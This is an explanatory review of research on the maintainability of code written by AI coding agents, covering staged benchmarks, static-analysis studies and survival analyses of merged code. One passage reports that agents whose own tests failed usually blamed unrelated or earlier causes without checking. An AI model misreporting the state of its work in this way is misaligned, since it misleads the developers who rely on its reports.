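The comparison's most serious weakness is that no human programmers attempted the same problems. The decision logic in small command-line tools may naturally be concentrated in one place, so people who built them from these specifications might have scored well above 0.34.

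### Asking agents for cleaner code

In the standard prompt, Orlanski's team told agents that they only needed to solve the specification, which does little to encourage good design. The team therefore tried two other prompts on three OpenAI models. One listed habits to avoid, including oversized functions, deep nesting and needless error checks. The other told the agent to plan first, write a simple solution and then tidy it.

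The list of bad habits had a large effect:

| Model | Erosion, standard prompt | Erosion, with the list | Strict solve rate, standard prompt | Strict solve rate, with the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

A few lines of instruction brought two of the three models below the human average of 0.34. On this measure, that removed what had looked like a basic difference between agents and people.

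The team summarizes the improvement as "up to a third" and adds that the prompts did not slow the decay. Their detailed results are somewhat better. Verbosity fell by 28% to 36%, which roughly fits the summary, but erosion fell by 34% to 58%. With the list, GPT-5.4's code became cleaner over a run. The other two models' code started cleaner but still got worse.

The two prompts together also raised the price of a checkpoint by 12% on average, and GPT-5.5 solved 11 fewer of the 196 checkpoints with the list. Some of that drop could be due to chance, since one early failure can lose an agent up to eight checkpoints. But a team that adopts such a prompt should check that the agent's code still works as often as before.

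### Results for newer models

In late November 2026, Snorkel AI listed 34 runs, including these:

| Model and effort setting | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 66.3% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
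| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |

The isolated rate ignores earlier checkpoints, and the core rate counts only tests of the main behaviour. GPT-6 Astra has the highest strict rate on the list, but it solved only three more checkpoints than GPT-5.5. With more effort, both newer models wrote tidier code at three to four times the cost, but Opus 5.5 didn't solve more checkpoints. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were not yet on the list.

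Verbosity scores from different dates aren't comparable. In October, Snorkel AI gave GPT-5.5 a verbosity of 0.27, with wasteful patterns on 25% of lines. By late November, the same run had a verbosity of 0.32, with wasteful patterns on 89% of lines, but its erosion score hadn't changed. Verbosity is supposed to count every line with a wasteful pattern, so it can't be 32% if those lines make up 89%. Snorkel AI seems to have changed how it calculates both verbosity and wasteful patterns without updating the descriptions. The list also includes unlabeled runs that used the quality prompts, which is why GPT-5.4 appears three times with very different erosion scores.

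### Why so few checkpoints count as solved

The strict rule understates the quality of agents' typical work. An agent that mishandles one rare case at the first checkpoint fails the whole problem, even if it builds everything afterwards perfectly. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each of five checkpoints would have a strict rate of 19%. Judging by the core rates, current agents seem to usually get the main behaviour right and fail on the rest, including edge cases.

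Agents have to work out many of those edge cases from the description, because they can't see the tests. Snorkel AI defends this by saying that part of what it wants to measure is whether agents think of obvious cases. That is reasonable for cases like an unreadable file. But a developer who wasn't sure whether a parcel of exactly 20 kg counts as heavy could ask someone, which these agents couldn't do.

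Nobody reviewed the agents' code between checkpoints either, so the results apply to agents left alone. A team that reviews and restructures the code as it goes, as Maganti did for his second version, could do much better.

### Replaying the history of real projects

Other benchmarks take their tasks from the histories of real projects, so the later requests are ones that developers worked on. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 98 milestones from seven open-source projects in five programming languages. A milestone is a group of related changes, and it becomes available once the agent has submitted the milestones it depends on. Agents attempted the milestones in an independent version, where each one started from the developers' code, and in a continuous version, where agents kept building on their own code.

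Scores were above 80% in the independent version and at most 38% in the continuous one. Each score combines recall and precision, so it is not a pass rate, though it is sometimes quoted as one. Recall is the share of the tests for new behaviour that the agent made pass. Precision is, roughly, the share of changed test results that changed for the better. If an agent makes nine of ten new tests pass and breaks ten old ones, its recall is 0.9 and its precision is 0.5 (the formula adds one to the numerator and the denominator, giving 10/20). The score is the harmonic mean, 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%, for a change that a maintainer would reject. The best agent fully completed 13.4% of milestones in the continuous version.

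Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate, but precision stopped improving. Unrepaired failures accumulated and spread to later milestones. Scores fell most in scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93% on independent milestones and 21% on continuous ones. The strongest model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, so newer agents may do considerably better.

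*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models and removed one objection to SlopCodeBench by specifying the names, interfaces and error messages its tests expect. Each of its 73 tasks follows one feature of a real project through two to ten stages. The agent stays in one session and never learns whether it passed a stage. Across ten agents, 62.7% of runs passed the first stage, but only 28.5% produced a complete, working feature. The same two rates were 83.6% and 49.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 67.1% and 37.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Only two runs succeeded on a task with five or more stages.

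A drop of this size could occur even if the code wasn't getting harder to extend, because a complete feature has more parts that can fail. Agents that had passed every stage so far passed the next one about 70% of the time. The average task has 3.6 stages, so if agents passed 62.7% of first stages and continued at that 70% rate, about 25% of runs would pass every stage. The actual figure was slightly higher.

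### Untidy code or unnoticed errors

Agents may fail at later stages because their code has become hard to change or because it contains errors they never noticed. Restructuring the code helps with the first problem, and better testing helps with the second. So far the evidence points mostly to unnoticed errors.

In SlopCodeBench, erosion hardly predicted whether an agent would solve the next checkpoint. The correlation was −0.02, where 0 means no relationship and −1 or 1 means a perfect one. Erosion was weakly correlated with higher cost (0.17), but the number of lines predicted cost much better (0.50). Orlanski's team got similar results with other complexity thresholds and other ways of weighting size. Eroded programs therefore seem a bit more expensive for agents to extend, but about as likely to work afterwards as less eroded ones.

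Wang and colleagues found that agents got a stage's new behaviour working 70.2% of the time after passing the previous stage, compared with 22.6% after failing it. Difficult tasks would produce some of this gap, but a gap remained when they compared agents at the same stage of the same task (72.6% against 29.0%). Among runs without any failures so far, the pass rate did not trend downward at later stages. This fits the idea that agents can keep extending their own code when it is correct, though the runs that got that far may have had easier tasks.

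The agents never noticed an earlier failure in 94.9% of the stages that followed one. When they did notice, they repaired it in 34 of 50 cases. Their own tests were little help, because only 52.7% of the stages that ended with those tests passing also passed the hidden tests. When their own tests failed at the end of a stage, agents usually said the failure was unrelated to their change or predated it. They checked that explanation against the earlier code in only 23 of 321 cases.

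The two replay studies disagree on how often agents break behaviour that used to work. Deng and colleagues consider such breakage the main obstacle, but Wang and colleagues found it in only 3.3% of the runs in which all the new features worked. Newer models may break existing behaviour less often. The tasks also differ, since a milestone in Deng's benchmark changed 27 files on average, while a stage in Wang's changed about eight.

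Pan and colleagues made the most direct comparison by giving agents the same task twice, once on the developers' code and once on the agent's own. The agent's code was at a disadvantage only when it already failed some of its earlier tests. This happened in 68% of cases, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with every test passing. Neither the size nor the complexity of an agent's earlier changes predicted when they would get in the way of the next one.

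One of their examples shows that code can pass its tests and still cause failures later. An agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The original developer had defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent repaired only the lines that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. By the third task, the file contained newer code from the project's history that relied on the developer's definitions, and eight of ten tests failed on the agent's version. These failures are technical debt in the usual sense, but they are also partly a product of the method, because the newer code had been written to fit the developer's design. An agent that wrote all the code itself would not have had that conflict.

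The study by Patel and colleagues remains the main evidence that working agent code can be worse to build on. An AI judge examined cases where an agent had altered a program's input checks or error handling, and found that the next agent left the alteration unchanged in 86% of them. It linked the alteration to the failing test in only 21%, so most of the failures have some other cause.

Pan's sequences had three changes each, and the developers' versions of those changes had a median of 17 lines, so damage that takes 50 changes to build up would not have appeared. Even so, if an agent is going to maintain the delivery program, its owner should keep the tests from every earlier change, add some that the agent didn't write, and run them all after each new change. She should also ask for clean code from the start, since that takes little extra effort. If the freelancer will be working on the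 program too, the owner has a further reason to keep it tidy, because all of these experiments used another agent as the next developer and so didn't measure how untidy code affects people.

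## Inspecting the code for complexity, duplication and warnings

A static analysis tool can inspect an existing repository in minutes, whereas handover tests and staged benchmarks need new experiments. Researchers can therefore study thousands of real projects, including versions from before the developers used AI. It is harder to tell what the resulting counts mean for the people who maintain the code.

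### What the counts predict

SonarQube, a widely used analysis tool, measures cognitive complexity, which, unlike cyclomatic complexity, adds a penalty for nesting. In the three lines from the delivery program, the two decisions come one after the other and score 1 each, for a total of 2. If the shop charged for express delivery only on heavy parcels, the second decision would be nested inside the first and score 2, for a total of 3. The cyclomatic complexity would be 3 in both cases.

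Longer files tend to have both higher complexity and more faults, so a complexity score is only useful as a predictor if it improves on line count alone. When agents maintained the code, erosion scores hardly predicted whether the next change would work.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked for a link between code complexity, warnings and later output in about 2,000 open-source projects. Its coefficients imply that doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines its developers add the next month by about 39%, and doubling its warnings by about 33%. (The paper's text gives larger figures, which don't follow from the coefficients.) This suggests that complexity and warning counts reflect something that slows developers down. But the study didn't count later faults or time any repairs, and a month of careful repairs may add very few lines.

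### Before and after Cursor

In their study, He and colleagues mainly wanted to find out what happens when a project adopts Cursor. Because adopters may already be busier than other projects, the researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time instead of levels.

Suppose warnings rise from 100 to 150 in a project that adopts Cursor, and from 80 to 100 in a similar project that doesn't. The first count grew by a factor of 1.5 and the second by 1.25. If the adopter would otherwise have grown like its counterpart, Cursor accounts for a factor of 1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 1.2, or a 20% rise. Logarithms turn the division into a subtraction, which gives the method its name:

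effect = (log 150 − log 100) − (log 100 − log 80) = log 1.2

Nobody can observe how the adopter would have grown without Cursor, but the two groups followed similar trends before adoption, which makes the assumption more plausible.

He and colleagues found 806 repositories whose developers had added a Cursor configuration file between January 2024 and March 2025. (An earlier version of the paper counted 807.) They estimated how likely other projects were to adopt Cursor in the same month, based on their age, their activity in each of the previous six months and their earlier history. They matched each adopter with three projects that had a similar likelihood and the same main programming language but never adopted Cursor. Some adopters shared matches, so the comparison group had 1,380 projects.

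Because the projects adopted Cursor at different times, the researchers fitted a model to all the months when projects were not using it. They used the model to predict how the adopters' later months would have looked without Cursor, then averaged the differences between the predicted and actual results. The appendix repeats the analysis with a method that estimates the effect separately for each group of projects that adopted Cursor at the same time.

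| Outcome | Main estimate (95% interval) | Alternative method (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +3% (−6 to +12) | −1% (−13 to +14) |
| Lines added per month | +29% (+4 to +58) | +54% (+14 to +108) |
| Warnings | +30% (+18 to +44) | −10% (−30 to +14) |
| Share of lines duplicated | +7% (−2 to +17) | 0% (−15 to +16) |
| Cognitive complexity | +42% (+27 to +57) | −4% (−23 to +20) |

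Developers added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months. In the main analysis, warnings and complexity stayed high throughout the six months plotted.

### More code or more complicated code

Warnings and complexity are totals for the whole codebase, so both normally rise as it grows. He and colleagues therefore fitted another model that tracks size, output and quality from month to month. Growth in the codebase explained most of the rise in both counts. After accounting for that growth, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still 9% higher than in comparable projects (interval about 3% to 16%). The model holds the previous month's complexity fixed, so small monthly increases could add up to more than 9%. The 25% figure in the paper's discussion doesn't match its results.

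The alternative method's results cast doubt on even this modest conclusion. He and colleagues suggest that the alternative method is less precise because many of the adoption groups were small. Low precision would widen the intervals, but the two methods' intervals for warnings and complexity don't overlap. It may matter more that, as they note, the main method adjusts for each project's current size, which Cursor can change, while the alternative uses only the project's characteristics before adoption. They prefer the main method but ask readers to treat the quality results with caution.

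Many of the new warnings were also fairly minor. In a sample that the researchers didn't adjust for other trends, new warnings about naming rose from 12 to 33 per project per month after adoption, while those about logic errors rose from 7.6 to 9.7.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* applied the same main method to coding agents, which most of its projects adopted in spring and summer 2025. It found that warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%, with little change in duplication. But two months before the first agent's pull request, complexity was already higher in projects that had used AI editors than in the matched projects, so some of the difference can't be due to the agents.

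*A Few Pages of Markdown* divided these projects by whether their repositories contained instructions or settings for AI tools. Where an agent was the first AI tool, complexity rose by 53% without such files and by 27% with them. The files may not be the cause, since teams that write them may also be more careful in other ways. The gap is still a reason to doubt one popular reading of the Cursor study, which Bowley's blog post *AI Is still making code worse* takes as evidence against blaming users for poor code. The study measured the tool and its users together, so it can't separate their effects.

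### Comparing pieces of similar length

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, compared pieces of code instead of whole projects. They searched GitHub for comments crediting code to an AI tool and identified the function or file each comment described. They then matched each function or file with code of similar length in the same language and repository, written before the first sign of AI there. This gave them 36,855 functions and other small units, and 7,471 files.

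The AI code and the older human code had nearly the same structure and complexity, but the AI code had more comments. CodeQL, a tool that looks for security problems and other defects, produced 10.0 alerts per thousand lines of AI code and 13.6 per thousand lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost equal, although results varied by language, and the AI code had more alerts in C. About 14% of the lines in the AI code were duplicates, compared with 28% in the human code.

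These results are compatible with He's finding on warnings, because a project can accumulate more warnings if its developers add more code of the same quality. But matching by length can hide that AI code is longer than necessary. If an agent takes 100 lines to do what a developer would do in 50, Mao's method compares those 100 lines with 100 human lines, and the extra 50 don't count against the agent. The sample may also be unusually good, since it contains only code that people chose to keep and were willing to label.

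Although AI-involved code had fewer alerts, Mao and colleagues found that developers made more follow-up changes to it within 90 days and were slightly more likely to fix it.

### How long the warnings last

A warning that someone removes the next day does little harm. To see how many warnings remain, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, collected about 302,600 commits with an explicit sign of AI authorship from 6,299 repositories. They ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit, then looked for the same issues in the latest version of the project.

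About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, and those commits averaged 17.5 issues each. Of the 484,366 issues, 89.3% were code smells, such as unused variables or code that catches all errors and ignores them. AI commits removed slightly more smells than they added, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed.

Overall, 22.7% of the issues that Liu and colleagues tracked were still there in the latest version:

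| Age of the issue | Share still present |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 22.8% |

The share barely changes with age, which suggests that developers remove most issues early and leave the rest alone. But the groups come from different projects and tools, so this is only a rough guide. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web data, an agent used a variable it had never defined, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix the error. In ArchiveBox, which saves copies of web pages, someone fixed an overly broad error handler within hours.

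The 22.7% survival figure is approximate. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand and found that about 86% were real and that the software had correctly classified about 85% as surviving or resolved. The software also counted an issue as resolved if someone deleted the whole file. More importantly, Liu and colleagues had no human comparison group, because unlabelled commits may also contain AI code. If the same share of issues in human commits lasts as long, the figure describes how developers treat warnings in general.

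### GitClear's early signal

GitClear, which sells code analytics, was one of the first to report a decline. GitClear (2024) examined 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and projected that churn, the share of lines that developers revert or update within two weeks of writing them, would be twice as high in 2024 as in 2021. Its next report covered 211 million lines. According to GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics*, the share of changes that moved existing code, often a sign that developers were reorganising it for reuse, fell from 25% in 2021 to less than 10%.

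Those reports tracked all code together, whether or not AI had helped to write it. Slides in LeadDev's *Three Themes of AI Code Sabotage* (2025) show that GitClear took its yearly AI adoption figures from developer surveys. Many other things changed in those years, including who was programming, what they were building and which companies supplied data. Any of these changes could have made duplication rise as AI use grew.

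GitClear has since begun to measure AI use directly. In January 2026 it reported that heavy users produced 4 to 10 times as much durable code as people who didn't use AI, and 9 times as much churn. Relative to the durable code they produced, heavy users therefore had between slightly less churn than non-users and more than twice as much. GitClear notes that the gap in output partly reflects who uses AI most.

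Its latest report, with the software company GitKraken, covers 623 million changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) summarizes the main results. AI-assisted commits now make up a quarter of all commits. Duplication is up 81%, moved code is down 70%, and changes to code more than a year old are down 74%. Error masking, a new measure of code that suppresses errors without dealing with their causes, is up 47%. Duplication and churn have started to level off.

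The report still compares different years, so the same objection applies. By a rough calculation, if commits are of equal size and code written without AI is as repetitive as before, AI-assisted commits would need more than four times the old rate of duplication to raise the total by 81%. That is possible, but Mao and colleagues found less duplication in AI code, and the Cursor study found no clear change. Part of the disagreement may come from definitions. GitClear counts any five repeated lines, while SonarQube usually requires at least ten repeated statements or 100 repeated tokens (words and symbols), so GitClear would count many short copies that SonarQube would not.

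### What the tools miss

All these counts depend on patterns that a program can detect. Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, started instead from problems that developers had noticed. They read 230 commits that fixed faults blamed on AI and 453 exchanges in which a developer or ChatGPT acknowledged a mistake, and interviewed 20 people who use AI for coding. From these they identified 87 types of issue.

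Automatic tools should catch some of them easily. A compiler or type checker can often detect a call to a function that doesn't exist, which was one of the most common problems. Other examples would look normal to most tools:

| What the AI did | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Updated a security library but invented the checksum used to verify the download | Running the download |
| Called `selectRelevantChunks()` where the task needed `selectChunks()` | Knowing what each function is for |
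| Sorted the options in a poll alphabetically, for no reason | Knowing the intended order |
| Removed methods it had written earlier while adding new ones | Tests kept from the earlier request |
| Rebuilt a component that the project already had | Familiarity with the project |

A duplicate detector can miss the maintainability problem in the last example if the new version uses different wording. It could miss the refund form's copy of the charging rules for the same reason.

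Tufano and colleagues searched for mistakes that developers had admitted, so they can't show how common each type is in AI code generally. Developers rarely write in a commit message that Copilot produced a confusing design, but 19 of the 20 people interviewed mentioned maintainability or readability.

### Checking one project

A team can use the same tools on its own code without repeating the studies' main mistakes.

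1. **Take a baseline.** Run the analyser on monthly versions of the code from at least six months before the team adopted AI, with the same settings throughout. A single "before" measurement can't show whether warnings were already rising. If a similar project in the company hasn't adopted the tool, measure that too and compare the changes.
2. **Normalise by size, but keep the totals.** If a project goes from 60 warnings in 4,000 lines to 90 in 9,000, the rate falls from 15 per thousand lines to 10. Its keepers still have 30 more warnings and 5,000 more lines to look after, so the team should also ask whether the new features needed that much code.
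3. **Compare like files.** Match new files with older ones in the same language, of similar length and from the same part of the project. Leave out tests, generated files and other people's libraries.
4. **Sort the warnings by kind.** An undefined variable can crash the program, while an unused one takes seconds to delete. Note which serious warnings are still there after three months.
5. **Read a sample by hand.** Choose about 20 AI-assisted changes at random, including some without warnings, and mix in older human changes without labelling either. The reader should look for the kinds of mistake in Tufano's examples and run the code wherever a value or a function looks doubtful.

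Reviewing 20 AI-assisted changes is enough to find common problems but not rare ones. If the reader finds no serious problems in those 20, up to about 14% of all such changes could still have one.

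## Following merged code through later changes

A project's history shows how people changed code after it was written, which static analysis of a single version can't show. The two methods can lead to conflicting conclusions, as they did in the study by Mao and colleagues. Other researchers have followed merged code for up to a year to find out how soon someone changes it, why, and who makes the change.

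Coding agents are easier to study this way than earlier assistants because many agents sign their commits or open pull requests from their own accounts. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) contrasts these traces with the before-and-after comparison in GitClear's early reports.

### Tracking a line

The most detailed studies follow single lines, roughly as follows:

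1. Take a merged pull request and list every line it added to the project's source files. Each line's life begins at the merge.
2. Find the last version of the project that still contains the line. Git, the program that stores most projects' histories, has a command for this.
3. Open the next commit, check that it really changed or deleted the line, and record its date, author and message.
4. If nobody has touched the line by the study's last day, mark it as censored, which means only that it lasted at least that long.

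The second step is easy to get wrong. Suppose the rule for heavy parcels is on line 1 of the delivery program and someone adds a comment above it. The rule moves to line 2, and a tracker that keeps checking line 1 will report that the rule changed. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) compared this method with one that follows the line itself through moves and renamed files. When they checked 299 lines by hand, about 99% of the changes reported by the second tracker were real, compared with 36% for the tracker that used line numbers.

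### Why lines change

A survival study records the end of a line's life whatever the reason for the change. The change may repair a fault, as when the delivery program's owner corrected `weight > 20`. It may reflect the shop's growth, as it would if she later rewrote the same line to add a price band for very heavy parcels. Or it may clean up neglected code, as it would if the freelancer replaced the refund form's copy of the rules with a call to the shared ones.

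Long survival is just as ambiguous. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 projects. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many commits. The code may have been good, but Sawada and colleagues warn that developers may also have avoided files they found hard to understand, and that some files may not have been in use.

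### Survival curves and hazard ratios

A survival curve shows the share of lines that nobody has changed after a given time. Suppose a study follows ten lines from several pull requests, counting days from when each line was merged. On day 10, a commit changes two of them, so 80% survive. Three others were merged later, so the study ends when they reach day 20. On day 40, someone changes one of the five lines still under observation. Four-fifths of those survive, so the curve falls to 80% × 4/5 = 64%. Counting three changes among ten lines would give 70%, but that would treat the three lines no longer observed as unchanged through day 40.

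A hazard ratio compares how fast two groups of lines change. If 10 in every 10,000 still-unchanged human lines change on a given day, and 15 in every 10,000 still-unchanged agent lines do, the hazard ratio is 1.5. A ratio below 1 means agent lines last longer, and a confidence interval that includes 1 means the data are consistent with no difference. If the ratio stays at 1.5 over time, then when 10% of human lines have changed, 1 − 0.9^1.5, or about 14.6%, of agent lines will have.

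Measuring only one cause of change is harder, because a line replaced for one reason is no longer there to be changed for another. Suppose new features replace 40 of 100 human-written lines in the first week, and bug fixes later change 6 of the remaining 60. In the agent's code, new features replace nothing, and bug fixes change 10 of 100 lines. Bug fixes have then changed 6% of all the human lines and 10% of the agent's, but the rate among lines still there to fix was 10% in both groups, so a careful study reports both figures.

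Lines in the same project also tend to change together. One commit that adopts a new formatting style can alter 5,000 lines at once, and a calculation that treats these as 5,000 separate events will give far too narrow an interval. Researchers can avoid this by clustering, which here means treating each project, rather than each line, as independent when they calculate the interval. For code written by the agent Devin, Rahman and colleagues' interval was 0.88 to 0.91 when they treated every line as independent, and 0.43 to 1.89 when they clustered by project.

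### More bug fixes at a similar overall pace

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed the lines added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. All the projects had used agents for at least three months. Xia and Miller compared agent lines with human lines in the same project, adjusted for file type, and clustered by project.

Overall, agent lines changed at about the same rate as human lines, with a hazard ratio of 1.11 (95% interval 0.85 to 1.45). In the raw counts, 76% of agent lines survived to the end, compared with 66% of human lines, but the agent lines were younger on average, so there had been less time for anyone to change them.

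The reasons for the changes differed more. The hazard ratio for corrective maintenance was 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12) for agent lines relative to human lines, and nearly all of that came from bug fixes. By 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. Xia and Miller got almost the same ratio, 1.46, with a second method that accounts for competing causes.

The relative difference is large, but at least 96% of the lines in both groups had needed no bug fix after six months. The size of the difference is uncertain. If the human figure is right, a rough calculation from the interval for bug fixes puts the agents' figure between 2.9% and 5.7%. Bug-fixing commits also often change lines that weren't faulty, and a line count doesn't measure how serious a bug was or how long it took to find.

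Xia and Miller also looked at whole projects month by month. When agents' share of the code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8% higher. The increase was about the same for commits by people, so people did some of the extra work too. However, agents' share and the odds of a corrective commit may both just have risen over time. The model gives each project its own baseline and adjusts for the number of commits, but not for the date.

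### Projects that skip review

The gap between agent and human lines varied widely from project to project. Xia and Miller tested six project characteristics that might explain this variation, and only the share of pull requests merged without review had a statistically significant link to it. The agents' hazard ratio was 1.75 times as high (1.01 to 3.04) in a project that reviews nothing as in one that reviews everything. It would be about 6% higher in a project that leaves 30% of pull requests unreviewed than in one that leaves 20%.

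This is limited evidence for review. The hazard ratio in this analysis covers changes of every kind, so it doesn't show that unreviewed agent code had more bugs. The interval only just excludes 1, and the researchers picked the six characteristics after exploring the data, which makes a chance finding more likely. Together, the six explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

Xia and Miller also misread one of their own results. Their table gives a multiplier of 1.90 for the share of changed files that are tests, which means agent code changed relatively faster in projects that worked more on their tests. They had expected the opposite, and their text groups weak testing with skipped review as a sign of poor safeguards that goes with a greater burden. The interval runs from 0.85 to 4.26, so the result isn't significant in either direction and doesn't support the idea that good testing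 protects a project.

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) compared how much review merged agent pull requests received with whether they needed a fix within 30 days. Across all projects, pull requests that needed a fix had received slightly less review. Within a project the pattern reversed, and a pull request with ten times as many review comments and similar items had 2.4 times the odds of a later fix. This is probably because difficult changes attract more discussion and more bugs. These comparisons can't separate the effect of review from the difficulty of the change. To do that, researchers would have to choose at random which changes get reviewed.

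### Eighty-eight analyses of the same code

Rahman and colleagues tested how far such results depend on researchers' decisions. They took 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests added to 215 projects, and identified nine choices that researchers have to make in every study of this kind. These include how to track a line, what to count as a change and whether to compare code within projects or across them. They combined the choices that affect survival into 88 analyses, 44 for Devin and 44 for a group of agents that people supervise more closely (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code). Plotting all the results in order of size gives a specification curve, which shows whether a finding holds up under most reasonable methods or only under a few.

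The researchers repeated the analyses 500 times, each time shuffling the labels showing who wrote each pull request, to find out how many of the 88 results would be significant by chance.

Code from the supervised agents lasted significantly longer than human code in 24 of its 44 analyses, more than the shuffled labels usually produced. It changed sooner in only one analysis, which used the unreliable line-number tracker. Most of the difference came from Copilot, whose lines were about a third less likely to change at any given time than human lines in the same projects (hazard ratio 0.65, interval 0.46 to 0.95). The intervals for the other three agents all included 1.

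The result for Devin depended on the method. When the researchers compared code across projects and treated every line as independent, Devin's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses. Clustering by project reduced that to three, about as many as shuffled labels would give. The 22 analyses that compared code within projects showed no significant difference. But only 31 projects contained both Devin's code and human code, so this comparison would have reliably detected only a difference of about threefold or more, and Devin's code could still be moderately better or worse.

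One pull request also strongly affected the result. It added 36,537 lines, 42% of all the lines from Devin, and hardly any of them changed. Counting each line once gives a hazard ratio of 0.90, while counting each pull request once gives 1.19. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), an earlier study of the same code, shows how much the two methods can differ. If one of 100 pull requests has 10,000 lines that someone soon reformats, and the other 99 have ten lines each that nobody touches, then 91% of the lines have changed but only 1% of the pull requests. The share of lines measures how much code changed, and the share of pull requests shows what usually happens to a contribution.

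### Deciding which changes are fixes

Xia and Miller's main finding depends on sorting commits into fixes and other changes, usually by their messages, which can be misleading. One commit in the Rahman data, with the message "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow", restyled 128 lines that Devin had written. A keyword search would classify it as a bug fix, but two of the three language models given the commit classified it as an improvement to existing code. In their earlier study, Rahman and colleagues found that the security keyword "auth" also matched "Co-authored-by", the phrase many agents use to sign their work.

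Rahman and colleagues tested several methods against 618 commits they had labelled by hand, using a score in which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Keyword rules scored 0.38 and the language models about 0.70. The agreement between two people who labelled the same commits was 0.68.

They then repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data. When they sorted changes mainly by keyword, agent lines received less corrective maintenance than human lines, with a hazard ratio of 0.68. When they used language models instead, the ratio was 1.37. Neither result was significant, but the two suggest opposite conclusions.

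This weakens Xia and Miller's finding but does not overturn it. Their method combined rules with a language model for unclear cases and scored 0.94 against 100 commits that one of them had labelled, so it may be much better than the keyword rules in the re-run. The more reliable version of the re-run also found an effect in the same direction as their 1.49.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues provide some independent support. They checked whether each fix repaired something the earlier pull request had introduced, with people labelling a sample and a language model judging the rest. By this standard, 3.7% of agent pull requests and 2.3% of human ones needed a fix within 30 days. Within the same projects, the agents' odds were 1.62 times as high (interval 1.10 to 2.39), although the comparison doesn't adjust for the size of the pull request. About 23% of agent pull requests were followed by a fix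 to one of the same files, but only a fifth of those had a fix that addressed the original change, so counting every later fix to a file would mostly count repairs to something else.

### Why other studies disagree

Two more studies reach conclusions that seem to conflict with these. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, found that human code lasted longer than code from every agent they studied. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found large differences between agents, some of which did better than people. The six studies measured quite different things:

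| Study | What it followed | For how long | Result for agent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller | Each line | Up to 13 months | Similar pace of change, more bug fixes |
| Rahman and colleagues | Lines, blocks and pull requests | 5 months or more | Copilot's lasts longer, Devin's unclear |
| Popescu and colleagues | Lines from a pull request's first commit | Up to 3 weeks | Changes sooner |
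| Sawada and colleagues | Whole files | 6 months or more | Fewer changes, fewer bug fixes |
| Kraishan | The most-changed file | 90 days | Depends on the agent |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Pull requests | 30 days | More verified fixes |

The length of a study matters because agent code may be more likely than human code to change early but less likely to change later. In the Rahman data, slightly more agent lines than human lines had changed after 30 days, but within about two months this had reversed. A three-week study would miss the reversal. The comparison group also matters. When Rahman and colleagues applied a version of Popescu's method to their own data, Claude Code and Devin did worse than people across all projects. Within the same projects, only Copilot differed clearly from people, and its code lasted longer.

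Kraishan's most striking result is that Claude Code's pull requests had a median of 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people's. The gap comes largely from dividing by the number of changed lines, because Claude Code's typical pull request changed 495 lines and a person's changed 52. At those sizes, both rates work out to between two and three follow-up commits per pull request.

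Kraishan also counted reverts, in which someone undoes an earlier change. He found reverts within 90 days of 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, 11.5% of people's and 14.5% of Devin's. He searched for revert messages among later commits to the pull request's most-changed file, so some of the reverts may have undone other people's work. The agents also had different users and tasks, and Kraishan cautions that the differences in revert rates reflect both the tasks and the quality of the code.

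Sawada and colleagues counted 181 fixes to agents' files and 284 to people's, which seems to contradict the finding that agents' code gets more bug fixes. But they counted every fix to a file, including fixes to code someone else added later. They also didn't match the files by size or purpose, so the agents' files may have been smaller or less heavily used.

### Who makes the repairs

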